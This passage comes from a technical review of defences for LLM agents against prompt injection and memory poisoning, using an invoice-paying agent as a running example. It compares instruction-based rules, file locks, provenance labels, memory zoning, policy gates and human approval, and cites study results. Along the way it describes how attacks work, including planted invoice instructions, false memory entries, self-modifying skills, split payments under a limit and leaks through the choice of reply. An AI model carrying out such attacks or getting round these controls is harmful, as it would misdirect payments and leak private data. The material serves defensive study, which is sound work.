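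The protection is a passage added to AGENTS.md, one of the files it is supposed to protect, and the appendix gives its exact wording. It instructs the agent to show the owner any change that could affect future sessions, to wait for approval, and not to make the change in the same message as the proposal. No software blocked a write, and the study doesn't describe any follow-up message in which the owner approved a change.

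An agent that obeyed this instruction perfectly would therefore have written nothing and scored 0% on both malicious and legitimate updates. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 came very close. Their scores show that they waited as instructed, but not how many legitimate updates would have been lost if the owner had replied. The test also wasn't a fair measure of whether the models could distinguish an attack from a legitimate update, because the instruction applied to both. Sonnet 4.5's results do give a hint, because its lapses did not favour legitimate changes. It wrote 16.8% of the malicious changes and 13.2% of the legitimate ones without waiting.

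The experiment gives no direct evidence about real locks. An operating system that denied the agent write access would also have stopped the 16.8%, whatever the model decided. Legitimate changes would still have to wait for someone with permission to make them. The total delay would depend on how often the file needs to change and how quickly someone responds, neither of which the study measured.

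### Locks enforced outside the model

*Dynamic Malicious Skills in Agentic AI* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares an instruction and a real lock as defences against the same attack. The attacker publishes a skill whose program is harmless, so a scan of the code on the marketplace finds nothing wrong. But the skill's documentation leads the agent to rewrite the program while using it.

The team tested the defences on 300 skills and 12 kinds of harm, using the coding agent OpenHands with Qwen3.6-35B. The attack succeeded 41.6% of the time with no defence and 21.4% when the system prompt included a rule against modifying skills. It never succeeded when the kernel, the core of the operating system, made the skill folder read-only and a monitor blocked attempts to copy the code elsewhere. All 300 skills still completed their ordinary tasks with the lock in place.

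Locking caused so little disruption because skills hardly ever need to change while running. Only one of the 300 had altered its own program in normal use, to get around a faulty file path. Of 15,067 skills whose documentation the team examined, 11 required the agent to modify the code, mostly to fill in settings such as an account name. But an agent keeps a memory file in order to add to it, so locking conflicts with learning much more for the invoice agent's notes than for its transfer skill.

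The lock only prevents changes to the skill, and the 0% applies to an attack that depends on making them. A read-only folder would not have stopped OpenClaw's hidden commands, which were in the program from the start. Chen and colleagues report no test against an attacker who has the agent write a new program somewhere else instead of copying the old one.

A company can combine several enforced measures, each of which leaves somebody able to make the change.

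| Measure | What it stops | Who can still make the change |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only files | The agent editing its rules or skills during a session | An administrator, or whoever installs the next version |
| Separate write permission | The component that reads invoices writing to memory or settings | The component with permission, if someone misleads it |
| Signed, versioned instructions | Edits by anyone without the key, and the return of an old version | Anyone who can use the signing key |
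| Approval outside the agent's channel | Changes that the agent makes alone or describes misleadingly | An approver who is deceived or in a hurry |
| Pinned tool descriptions | A vendor rewriting a description after approval | The vendor, before approval or by changing the tool itself |
| Rollback | Nothing in advance, but it removes a change afterwards | Any attacker, until someone notices |

Read-only protection suits the company's rule file, which may change once a year. The protection has to cover the folder as well as the file, because on many systems a program that can write to a folder can delete a read-only file and put another in its place. It also has to cover the settings that define the protection.

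Separate write permission lets the agent keep learning. The component that reads email proposes a note, and a different process, running under its own account, decides whether to store it. If that process accepts everything, it adds a step but doesn't stop the attack. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) recommends precise limits on what an agent may store as the simplest first line of defence. For instance, the company's process could reject any note that contains a bank account number, which would have stopped the false note in March.

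With signed instructions, the runtime checks a file before loading it. It loads file f with version number v and signature s only if

Verify(K, (f, v), s) = 1 and v ≥ v_last

K is the company's public key, and v_last is the highest version the runtime has already accepted. The version check is needed because old files still have valid signatures. Without it, if the spending limit was once 50,000 euros, an attacker could restore an old file with that limit without forging anything. The runtime must also refuse to start when the file is missing, because otherwise an attacker could remove the rules by deleting the file.

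*MutMem* (2026) applies signatures to memory so that an auditor can tell an authorised change from an unsigned edit, and it preserves the earlier state. A signature proves who authorised an entry but doesn't prove that the entry is true. If the memory software signs whatever the agent saves, a false entry will also get a valid signature.

Approval works best when the approver doesn't depend on the agent's account of the change. Under the instruction that Wang and colleagues tested, the agent itself would have presented the change to the owner in the chat. A safer design has ordinary software compare the old and new files and send the differences to the manager through a separate application. The manager can still approve a false bank account by mistake, particularly if similar requests arrive every day.

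The company pins a tool description by storing a fingerprint of the reviewed text, and the runtime rejects the tool if the text later differs. This prevents a currency service from passing review with a plain description and then adding instructions for the agent. Pinning doesn't detect a service that keeps its description but starts returning false exchange rates.

### Remembering a claim without acting on it

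The invoice agent has to learn new facts about suppliers, so the company can't block all changes to the agent's memory. *The Price of Safety* (2026) groups memory defences by whether they act when the agent writes an entry, when it retrieves one, or just before an entry affects a decision.

Screening entries as they are written to memory fails if a false entry looks ordinary. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested a memory system he develops by adding plainly worded false statements until they made up 1.2% of its contents. Accuracy on a standard memory test fell from 85% to 30%. The screening software caught most hidden instructions in other tests but rejected none of the 360 false statements. He points out that if a user has 20 playlists, an entry giving the number as 15 contains nothing for a filter to detect unless the filter already has the correct number.

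A filter can do better if it has something to compare the entry with. *MemPoison* (2026) reports that poisoning corrupted between 55% and 67% of results across ten undefended agents. Checking entries for consistency as they were written reduced that to 20.1%, and using a language model as a judge reduced it to 17.8%. Both rates are still too high for payments.

Karunanidhi also tested a defence at retrieval, where the system ranks entries by a weighted sum of their similarity to the question and the trustworthiness of their source. At the default setting, a trusted entry could outrank an untrusted one only if the untrusted entry's similarity score was higher by no more than 0.175. Phrasing the false statements like the expected questions had raised their similarity by 0.32, so the defence did almost nothing. A higher weight on trust worked when most untrusted entries were irrelevant to the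 questions. But when the correct answers came from untrusted sources, the system no longer retrieved them, and accuracy fell to 4%. This would be a serious problem for the invoice agent, which gets most of its information about suppliers from the suppliers themselves.

*ZoneClaw* (Ma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) lets the agent store outside claims but keeps them from guiding its actions. It divides OpenClaw's memory into a fixed policy, a trusted zone and an untrusted zone, and divides the agent into four roles. With this design, the invoice agent would handle the bank note in the following steps.

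1. An observer, which can't take outward actions, reads the March email and stores the claim with its source in the untrusted zone.
2. A gatekeeper compares the claim with the policy and the trusted zone. It finds nothing there to support the new account, so it leaves the claim where it is.
3. In April, a planner and an executor pay the invoice using only the policy and the trusted zone, and never read the note.

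The team tested four kinds of attack, including one that got the agent to copy outgoing emails to an attacker. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, 97 of 120 attacks succeeded without a defence, and 60 succeeded against a version of Cheng and Tsao's reader and actor adapted to persistent memory. None succeeded against ZoneClaw, which completed 114 of the 120 legitimate tasks. The attacker's claims were still stored in the untrusted zone in 119 trials, so the defence worked by withholding authority from them, not by refusing to store them. Across four models, ZoneClaw reduced successful attacks from 372 to 6 out of 480.

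The gatekeeper is still a language model reading text that an attacker wrote. When Ma and colleagues removed its comparison with trusted memory, it promoted the attacker's claims in 46 of 60 trials. Attackers who knew the design planted false approvals or split a claim into harmless-looking parts, and failed in all 30 attempts. However, the team ran these adaptive attacks on only one email task with one model. The prototype enforces the roles through separate prompts and lists of permitted tools, without operating-system locks on the zones.

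Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, takes the decision away from the model. Software labels each entry according to the channel it arrived through, and anything the agent derives from an untrusted entry is also untrusted. The agent therefore can't make the March email trustworthy by summarising it in its own words. The software allows a consequential action that uses a value v, such as an account number, only if

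U(v) = ∅ or |C(v)| ≥ 2 or the user has authorised this exact action

U(v) is the set of untrusted memories that support v, and C(v) is the set of independent trusted sources that confirm it. The supplier register and a confirmation from the bank would count as two such sources, but five emails repeating the same claim would count as none. The user's authorisation specifies the tool, the account and the amount, and works only once, so nobody can reuse it for a different payment.

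In tests on eight models, no attack succeeded against this design. Without a defence, 84% of direct attacks succeeded, as did 68% of those that disguised the origin of the false entry. A baseline modelled on CaMeL and FIDES did no better than no defence, because Louck built it to assume that memory is clean. The baseline fairly represents a system that trusts its stored notes, but it did not use the actual CaMeL or FIDES software.

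The design also allowed every legitimate action that had the required confirmation. It never automatically allowed a legitimate action without confirmation, so a supplier that really had changed bank would wait until someone checked. That delay is reasonable for payments. However, Louck wrote both the benchmark and the defence, and the accompanying proof depends on the software always labelling the channel correctly. The design also does not protect the agent's answers. The invoice agent could still tell the clerk that the supplier has a new account, and the clerk might then authorise the payment.

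### Undoing a change

If a false entry is saved, the company needs a way to remove it. A backup that the agent can't write to is enough to restore the rule file, but restoring the whole memory to its state before the March email would also delete every genuine note added since then.

*memorywire* (2026) describes a test in which researchers put 30 malicious entries into an agent's memory and scored attempts to recover. The score is

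RC = H(ER, UR) × RR

ER is the share of malicious entries removed, UR is the share of useful memory kept, and RR measures whether the removed material stays out of memory. H is the harmonic mean of ER and UR. It is zero if either is zero, so doing nothing and wiping the memory both score zero. Detectors that look for suspicious content scored 0.036, close to the score for doing nothing. Tracing entries to their source and rolling them back worked better.

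No automatic method could remove a malicious directive embedded in an otherwise genuine memory without also destroying the genuine part. A note might, for example, combine a supplier's correct delivery terms with the attacker's account number. The recovery tool sets such entries aside for a person to review. *MemSecBench* (2026) counts a repair as a failure if it deletes good memories along with bad ones, or if the malicious meaning survives in another form. That meaning could easily survive in a summary. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) cites earlier work that found leftover content after incomplete deletion and called verified forgetting an open problem.

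The company can make the repair easier by recording, each time the agent saves a note, which emails and earlier notes the agent used. Someone who discovers the false bank account in May can then find the March email, remove every entry derived from it, and keep the rest. The company can also use the record to identify the April payment, but must go through the bank to recover the money.

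## Checking each action outside the model

Locked files stop an attacker from rewriting the invoice agent's rules, but the agent still acts on text that outsiders wrote. Software outside the model can still stop an action after the agent proposes it and before it is carried out. If the agent proposes to transfer 4,200 euros, the software can check where the account number and the amount came from, whether a fixed rule permits the transfer, and whether the transfer serves the clerk's request. These checks catch different attacks. If an invoice shows a false account number, the payment appears to serve the clerk's request and may be under the spending limit, but the first check can catch it because the number did not come from the supplier register.

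### Provenance labels and how they combine

A provenance label is a tag that records which sources a value came from. Code outside the model stores the label, so the model can't change it. CaMeL, whose planner writes a program before any component reads untrusted text, attaches two kinds of tag to every value. Nikolaou and colleagues describe these as Sources, which record where the value came from, and Readers, which record who may see it. Before each tool call, CaMeL's interpreter runs a short Python function that takes the arguments and their tags and returns whether to allow the call, with a reason. One such function denies a password change unless the new password came from a trusted source.

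Labels have to survive computation, or the agent could make a value look trustworthy by rewording it. In CaMeLoT, an extension of CaMeL, Nikolaou and colleagues rank sources from most to least trusted: constants in the program, the user's request, the output of outside tools, and answers from the reader. A computed value takes the least trusted label among its inputs. If a higher rank means less trust, then

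label(f(x₁, …, xₙ)) = max(label(x₁), …, label(xₙ))

A payment reference that combines the company's customer number with a phrase from an invoice is therefore untrusted. Confidentiality follows the same rule, so an answer that draws on a private file and a public file is private.

Different parts of a record may need different labels. The record of an approved invoice, for example, contains the company's approval and the supplier's description of the goods. A calendar entry's description is trustworthy if the user wrote it but not if an outsider did, and the software may have to open the entry to determine who wrote it.

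### Tracing a false account number

Suppose the company gives CaMeL a rule that the account number in a transfer must come from the supplier register. If the reader returns a false number from an attacker's invoice, the interpreter labels the number as coming from the reader. The rule then blocks the transfer, even if nobody has recognised the invoice as suspicious.

The same rule also blocks every honest payment if the program takes the account number from the invoice. The program therefore has to look up the number in the register, using the supplier's name from the reader. The number then depends on both the register and a name from an untrusted invoice, so under a strict reading of the combination rule it is still untrusted, and the payment is blocked again.

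The company could treat whatever the register returns as trusted, regardless of the name the agent looked up, but an invoice could then still influence which registered supplier gets the money. Or the program could take the supplier's name from the company's own record of approved invoices, so that every input to the lookup is trusted. This is safer, but the company must keep that record in a form that software can read.

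The amount needs similar treatment. An example rule in CaMeLoT forbids a transfer if either the recipient or the amount is untrusted, so the agent couldn't pay any sum it had read on an invoice. The program could read the amount from the purchase order instead. Even then, the labels wouldn't show whether someone had tampered with the register.

### Labelling the decision to act

Checking an action's arguments isn't enough if the planner has read untrusted text. For example, it might read an invoice with a planted instruction to pay the supplier twice, then propose a second transfer to the registered account for the amount on the purchase order. The account and amount are both trusted, so the check would miss that the invoice prompted the transfer.

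CaMeL avoids this problem because its planner chooses the actions before the system reads any invoice. Microsoft's FIDES calls its planner again after every action, so it has to track which data has reached the planner. According to *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, FIDES labels messages and tool results by trust and confidentiality, and lets a call proceed only if the decision behind it rests on trusted input. The second transfer would fail this test. FIDES keeps untrusted results in variables partly so that the planner's later calls can still pass the test.

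### Leaks when every label is correct

A plan can reveal a secret through its choice between two harmless messages. Suppose the company keeps private notes on the highest price it would accept from each supplier. For each invoice, the plan has the reader use the invoice and the notes to decide whether a review is needed. If it is, the agent sends the supplier the fixed text "under review". Otherwise, it sends "received". Both texts are constants from the program, so they are public and the label check lets either through.

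Text planted in the invoice can get the reader to answer yes exactly when the price in the notes is above 10,000 euros. The supplier then learns from the acknowledgement whether the price is above that amount. Ten invoices with well-chosen thresholds could narrow the price down to one of 1,024 (2¹⁰) ranges.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proves that a simplified plan of this kind is insecure, using a proof that a computer has checked. Its definition of a leak compares two runs of the agent, r₁ and r₂, that have different secrets:

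leak(r₁, r₂) if and only if A(r₁) = A(r₂) and O(r₁) ≠ O(r₂)

A is what the attacker sends, and O is what the attacker observes. Some agents have to reveal private information to do their job. A calendar assistant, for example, tells people when its user is free. The paper therefore compares the real agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same checks, but whose model never obeys outside text. The real agent is secure if, whenever it lets an attacker tell two secrets apart, the reference agent could also have done so, perhaps in reply to a different message. In the branching example, the answer from the reference agent's model depends only on the attacker's email, so the reference agent reveals nothing about the notes. The real agent does reveal something about them, so it is not secure.

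CaMeL has a strict mode that also labels values with the conditions that led to them. This mode should close this channel, although the proofs don't cover it. But it would also make both acknowledgements private, so the agent could send neither. A less restrictive fix for this plan is to give the reader the invoice without the notes, so that its answer can't depend on them.

Blocked actions can still leak data. In another of the paper's examples, the software correctly blocks every message containing private data, but an attacker who can read the blocked requests learns the data. An automatic error message to a supplier should therefore not repeat what the agent tried to send.

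These results concern only leaks. An agent would still be secure under the definition if an invoice caused it to make a false payment without revealing any information. It would also be secure if the software blocked its every action, so a company has to measure utility separately.

### Fixed rules for tools

Many rules don't require the software to trace values. Progent has a small language for rules about which tools an agent may call and with what arguments. AgentSpec also has a language for rules that software enforces while the agent runs. In such a language, the company could permit transfers only to registered accounts and require a recorded approval for any transfer above 5,000 euros.

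A rule about single calls misses the attack that splits 12,000 euros into three payments of 4,000. To catch it, the software has to remember earlier payments and apply the limit to their sum:

x + S ≤ 5,000

Here x is the proposed payment, and S is the total the agent has already paid on the same invoice. The second payment of 4,000 would then need a manager's approval. Qu and colleagues point out that Progent's guarantees are reliable only relative to its policies. Without a rule about running totals, the software will correctly enforce the wrong limit on each of the three payments.

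Another simple rule, which *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* calls a fence, withdraws tools once the agent has read untrusted text. The paper proves that planted instructions add no leaks if the software permanently withdraws every tool they could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof covers any plan and any choice of which text the model obeys, on two main conditions. Each planted instruction must trigger a single call, and the times at which the model obeys must be fixed in advance, so that they can't depend on a secret. The paper assumes that the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing.

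The company can't withdraw the transfer tool, because the agent needs it to pay the invoices after reading them. But the Friday payments don't require email or web access, and withdrawing both before the agent opens the first invoice would stop it from sending the supplier register to a stranger. If the company withdraws them later, the agent could follow an instruction planted in an invoice before they are gone. Restoring them for the clerk's next request is also unsafe while the old invoices are still in the context, so the company should start a new session first.

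Even a new session may load the attacker's text from memory. In the paper's model of the attack on ChatGPT's stored memories, a fence failed when it treated loading the memory as part of a trusted start-up, but worked when it treated the memory as untrusted text.

A limit on the number of calls doesn't stop an attacker from using the calls it allows. If an agent may send one email per session and obeys a planted instruction before sending its own reply, the attacker's email goes out and the software blocks the legitimate reply.

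### Checking a plan before it runs

CaMeL applies its rules as the program runs, so it may refuse the last action after the agent has completed the earlier ones. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to check the whole program before it runs. It works in four steps.

1. The planner writes its program as usual.
2. CaMeLoT converts the program into a diagram of states and possible transitions, and marks each state with the tool the program calls there and the labels of its arguments.
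3. A model checker, a program that examines every path through such a diagram, compares the paths with the rules.
4. If a path breaks a rule, CaMeLoT describes that path to the planner, which revises its program. Otherwise CaMeL runs the program with its usual checks.

The rules are formulas about the order of events. One for the invoice agent might be

AG(transfer → lookup_done)

where A stands for every possible path and G for every point along it. No path may reach a transfer before the agent has consulted the supplier register. Another formula could require that the agent eventually pays every invoice it opens or reports it to the clerk. A check on individual calls can't express that requirement, because an agent that silently skips an invoice makes no forbidden call.

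A single lookup for the first supplier satisfies the first formula for every later transfer, so the company still needs provenance labels to tie each account number to the register. CaMeLoT can't compare a payment with the 5,000-euro limit if the amount becomes known only when the program runs. It also can't determine how often a loop will repeat, so it allows for any number of repetitions and may reject a safe program.

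In one test, the team wrote seven rules for an agent that handles security alerts, such as requiring human approval before it disconnects a computer. For each rule, they also wrote a program that broke it. CaMeLoT caught all seven programs, and a simplified version of CaMeL caught one. The team had chosen rules that CaMeL can't easily express, so the result confirms that CaMeLoT works as designed but doesn't show how often such violations occur. In another test, a user who was short of time told the agent to skip the approval. CaMeLoT rejected the resulting plan, so the company's rule took priority over the user's request without a model having to decide between them.

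CaMeLoT could reproduce 22 of the 28 rules that CaMeL uses on AgentDojo, the benchmark of simulated workplaces. The other six depend at least partly on facts available only at run time, such as who can read a shared file. The team also ran both systems on the benchmark's 97 ordinary tasks without attacks, using a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as the planner.

| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Both systems completed the task | 42 |
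| Only CaMeLoT completed it | 9 |
| Only CaMeL completed it | 7 |
| Both blocked the plan | 17 |
| Both allowed a plan that didn't do the task | 22 |

A stronger planner would probably avoid some of the 22 failures, but it might not help with all 17 blocked plans. Six of the blocked plans came from the 16 banking tasks. Some of AgentDojo's banking tasks, such as paying a bill from a file, require the agent to take payment details from a document, and a rule against untrusted recipients forbids this.

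### Dividing duties between proposer, gate and executor

Companies have long required one employee to prepare a payment and another to approve it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) applies this principle to an agent that runs commands on a Windows computer. A planner proposes an action, and a policy gate allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. The gate is ordinary software with 17 rules and uses no language model. An executor checks the gate's approval again before carrying out the action, and an auditor later reviews the log.

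The planner can submit an action as a structured record with a named operation and typed arguments, so the gate doesn't have to interpret a command that an attacker may have disguised. For the invoice agent, the record would contain the operation name "transfer", an account number, an amount and an invoice number.

Jing assumed that the attacker fully controls what the agent proposes. The benchmark has 313 cases, including 54 legitimate tasks and 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden command. Five of the disguised commands could never have run, so the success rates below cover the other 117.

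| Configuration | Disguised attacks permitted | Legitimate tasks denied |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
| Gate that matches the text of commands | 43.6% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 0% |
| All four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox accounts for all of the last reduction and all the denied tasks. The gate permitted work in some folders where the sandbox didn't allow writing, so the agent got approval for tasks that then failed. A company could avoid many of these failures by making the gate and the sandbox allow writing in the same folders.

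The 7.7% comes from a model of how the sandbox should behave. When Jing ran a subset of the attacks on the real system, five of the 66 that could be assessed (7.6%) had an effect. The close match is largely a coincidence, because the model had predicted an entirely different five among the commands he reran. Only one of the attacks that had an effect was a genuine escape, in which the agent deleted a file on a different disk volume, where the sandbox blocked writing but not deletion.

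The full system also wrongly permitted 23.0% of a set of cases separate from the disguised attacks. That rate matches 17 of the benchmark's 74 openly dangerous operations. It is pessimistic, because the study counts requests for human approval as granted, assuming that a compromised agent might approve itself. Even so, it is a reason not to treat the 7.7% for disguised attacks as the system's overall failure rate.

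For comparison, Jing told three models to require explicit approval before any dangerous action, with no software to enforce it. They permitted 89.8% to 100% of 59 disguised attacks. The same assumption inflates these figures, since a model that asked for approval as instructed counts as having failed. Unlike the software gate, which gives the same answer every time, the models gave the same answer on all five attempts in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model.

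Testing also exposed four programming faults that nobody had found by reviewing the design. One made the gate reject valid requests, so the system looked stricter than intended while part of it didn't work. One author ran the study on his own benchmark and a single computer, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to other systems. The lesson from the faults probably applies more widely, because they were ordinary mistakes in software of modest size.

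### Who writes the rules

Someone has to turn the company's policy into rules that software can apply. The finance department knows that it never pays unregistered accounts, but it may not know which tools can move money or how a tool names its arguments. The tool's developer knows the arguments but not the policy. A general assistant would need rules for many more tools, including rules for combinations of tools that nobody had considered.

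A language model can help write rules for a particular request. In an optional step of CaMeLoT, a model reads the user's request and proposes rules in a few fixed forms, for example that one action must come before another, or that only certain tools may change anything. Code rejects any rule that names an unknown tool and translates the rest into formulas. This prevents malformed rules, but the model can still propose a valid rule that permits too much. The model should work only from the clerk's own words, because a supplier's email pasted into the request would influence the rules.

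The agent must not be able to edit the result, and the locks on rule files described earlier can prevent this. Jing keeps the gate, its rules and its log outside the area the agent can write to, along with fingerprints that reveal any later change to the gate or the rules. The log also has to be complete. The original version lost about 10% of its records when two processes wrote to the log at once, and 31% with eight. Before a file lock stopped these losses, an auditor could have reviewed an untampered log and still missed a payment.

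### Checking an action against the goal

An action can have trusted arguments and break no rule, yet still not serve the clerk's request. For example, the company may have no rule to stop the agent from paying a registered supplier 900 euros for an invoice that isn't due for a month. Comparing the action with the request is an attempt to test action alignment, one of the four security properties that Siu and colleagues define.

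Task Shield, published in 2025, uses a language model to judge whether each instruction and each tool call contributes to the user's stated goal. Jing reports a 2.07% attack success rate with 69.79% utility on AgentDojo. Those figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they don't show how it would fare against attackers who know how it works. Qu and colleagues point out that the checking model is itself vulnerable to adaptive attacks. They also say that Task Shield does not protect the agent's judgement. For example, a biased choice between two suppliers can lead to a payment that looks relevant to the task.

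False information can defeat such a checker even if the checker works perfectly. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to order noodles from the highest-rated restaurant. The best restaurant is rated 4.5 and the attacker's is rated 3.9. The attacker controls only the descriptive tags on their own listing. If the attacker uses the tags to instruct the agent to choose this restaurant, an action checker blocks the order. If the attacker instead uses them to claim that the platform rates it 4.9, the agent chooses it and the checker approves, because the order appears to match the request.

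The NVIDIA team therefore screens each part of a tool's output before the agent reads it. A language model checks whether the part contains the kind of information that belongs there and whether it contradicts a more trusted source. The tags fail both tests because a merchant's tags should describe the food, and these contradict the platform's own rating of 3.9. What belongs in an email depends on the agent's earlier steps. If the agent opened the inbox to find a login code from GitHub, the model checks that the email contains a code and that GitHub sent it.

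Kariyappa and colleagues tested the screener with Gemma 4 31B as the agent, in six sets of tasks that included shopping, travel booking and software projects. The attacker could see the reasoning of both the agent and the defence, and could rewrite the planted text after each failure. With the screener, the average attack success rate fell from 84.7% to 2.3%, and the agent completed 92.5% of harmless tasks, compared with 90.6% without it.

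The screener would help the invoice agent less. Invoices normally contain an account number, so the screener would flag a false one only if it could compare it with the register. In the tests, the software also removed an entire email or document if any part of it failed. The agent might therefore drop a genuine invoice because of one odd sentence, and the supplier would go unpaid until somebody asked why.

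### A checker that reads the attacker's text

A checking model that reads the invoice reads the same planted text as the agent. An attacker could even add a separate sentence for the checker, perhaps claiming that the finance department had already reviewed the payment. The results for PIPES suggest that this isn't always easy, because its screener reads the untrusted text and still withstood most adaptive attacks. However, the attacker in those tests could change only one field or passage, and for some tools the researchers had specified in advance what each field should contain. The results may not apply to a checker that reads whole invoices without such specifications.

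The company can instead hide the invoice from the checker and show it only the clerk's request and the proposed call. The attacker's text could then reach the checker only through the call's arguments, and software can replace a free-text payment reference with a provenance label. But the checker would lack the information to judge many actions. A transfer of 4,200 euros for invoice 118 looks reasonable whether or not anyone approved it. The checker would need the company's approval record, and an ordinary program can compare the transfer with that record just as well. A model is more useful for actions that no rule anticipates, such as an email answering a supplier's complaint, but then it usually has to read the complaint.

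AttriGuard, another recent defence, tests what caused a call without having a model judge the text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* explains that AttriGuard runs the agent again with weakened versions of the outside text and blocks a call that doesn't recur. If the agent emails the supplier register to a stranger only when it sees the full invoice, the invoice probably caused the email. The method needs at least one extra run, and it may also block a legitimate call that depends on a detail missing from the weakened text.

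The software can also decide what the request allows before the agent reads anything else. In an optional step of CaMeLoT, a model that sees only the request proposes a rule. For the clerk's request to pay approved invoices, the rule could be that only the transfer tool may change anything outside the agent. No invoice can influence that rule, because the model proposes it without seeing the invoices. The rule would stop an email to a stranger but not an extra transfer, so the company would still need its checks on accounts and amounts. Jing likewise suggests using models for questions of context, with fixed rules overriding them on anything the rules can express, but he hasn't tested the combination.

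### Human approval

An approval is useful only if it applies to the action that the software carries out. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* compares two designs. In the first, the user's approval permits the agent's next email, whatever it contains. After the user approves a reply, the model can obey a planted instruction and send private data under that approval. The software then refuses the user's actual reply because the approval has been used. In the second design, the approval covers one exact message. A planted instruction can at most cause that message to be sent slightly early. This reveals something only to an attacker who can measure the timing and has made the agent try to send a secret that happens to match the approved text.

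For the invoice agent, the manager should therefore approve 12,000 euros to a particular account for a particular invoice, not "a transfer". Jing found two further requirements by experiment. His first version checked a description of the approved action but not the file that would run, and in two of seven tests someone could change that file after approval and delete a protected file. After he tied the approval to the file's exact contents, none of the seven attacks ran. An earlier version also let an agent reuse some approvals, and making each approval valid only once stopped every such attempt in the benchmark. If the manager doesn't respond, the system treats the request as refused.

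The approver also has to be independent of the agent. If the invoice agent can send its request to another agent that has authority to approve payments, the same planted text may persuade both, in which case the second approval adds no protection. People can be persuaded too. Jing found that the system refused a wider permission when nobody was available to approve it, but he didn't test how often a person would agree.

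People are more likely to approve requests carelessly when they get many of them. CaMeL and CaMeLoT each blocked 17 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks. If each block had instead triggered a request for approval, a person would have had to review more than one in six harmless tasks. Almost every request would be a false alarm, and a manager who has approved 50 in a row may not read the next one closely. The company can reduce the number of requests by letting fixed rules handle routine payments and referring only exceptions to the manager, such as a new bank account or an amount above the limit.

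As with changes to stored files, the manager shouldn't have to rely on the agent's explanation, because a sentence planted in an invoice can influence that explanation. Software should build the approval screen from the proposed call. The screen can show the original invoice next to the purchase order and the account in the register, and mark which values came from the supplier. If the account numbers on the invoice and in the register differ, the manager can phone the supplier, using the phone number in the register and not the one on the invoice.
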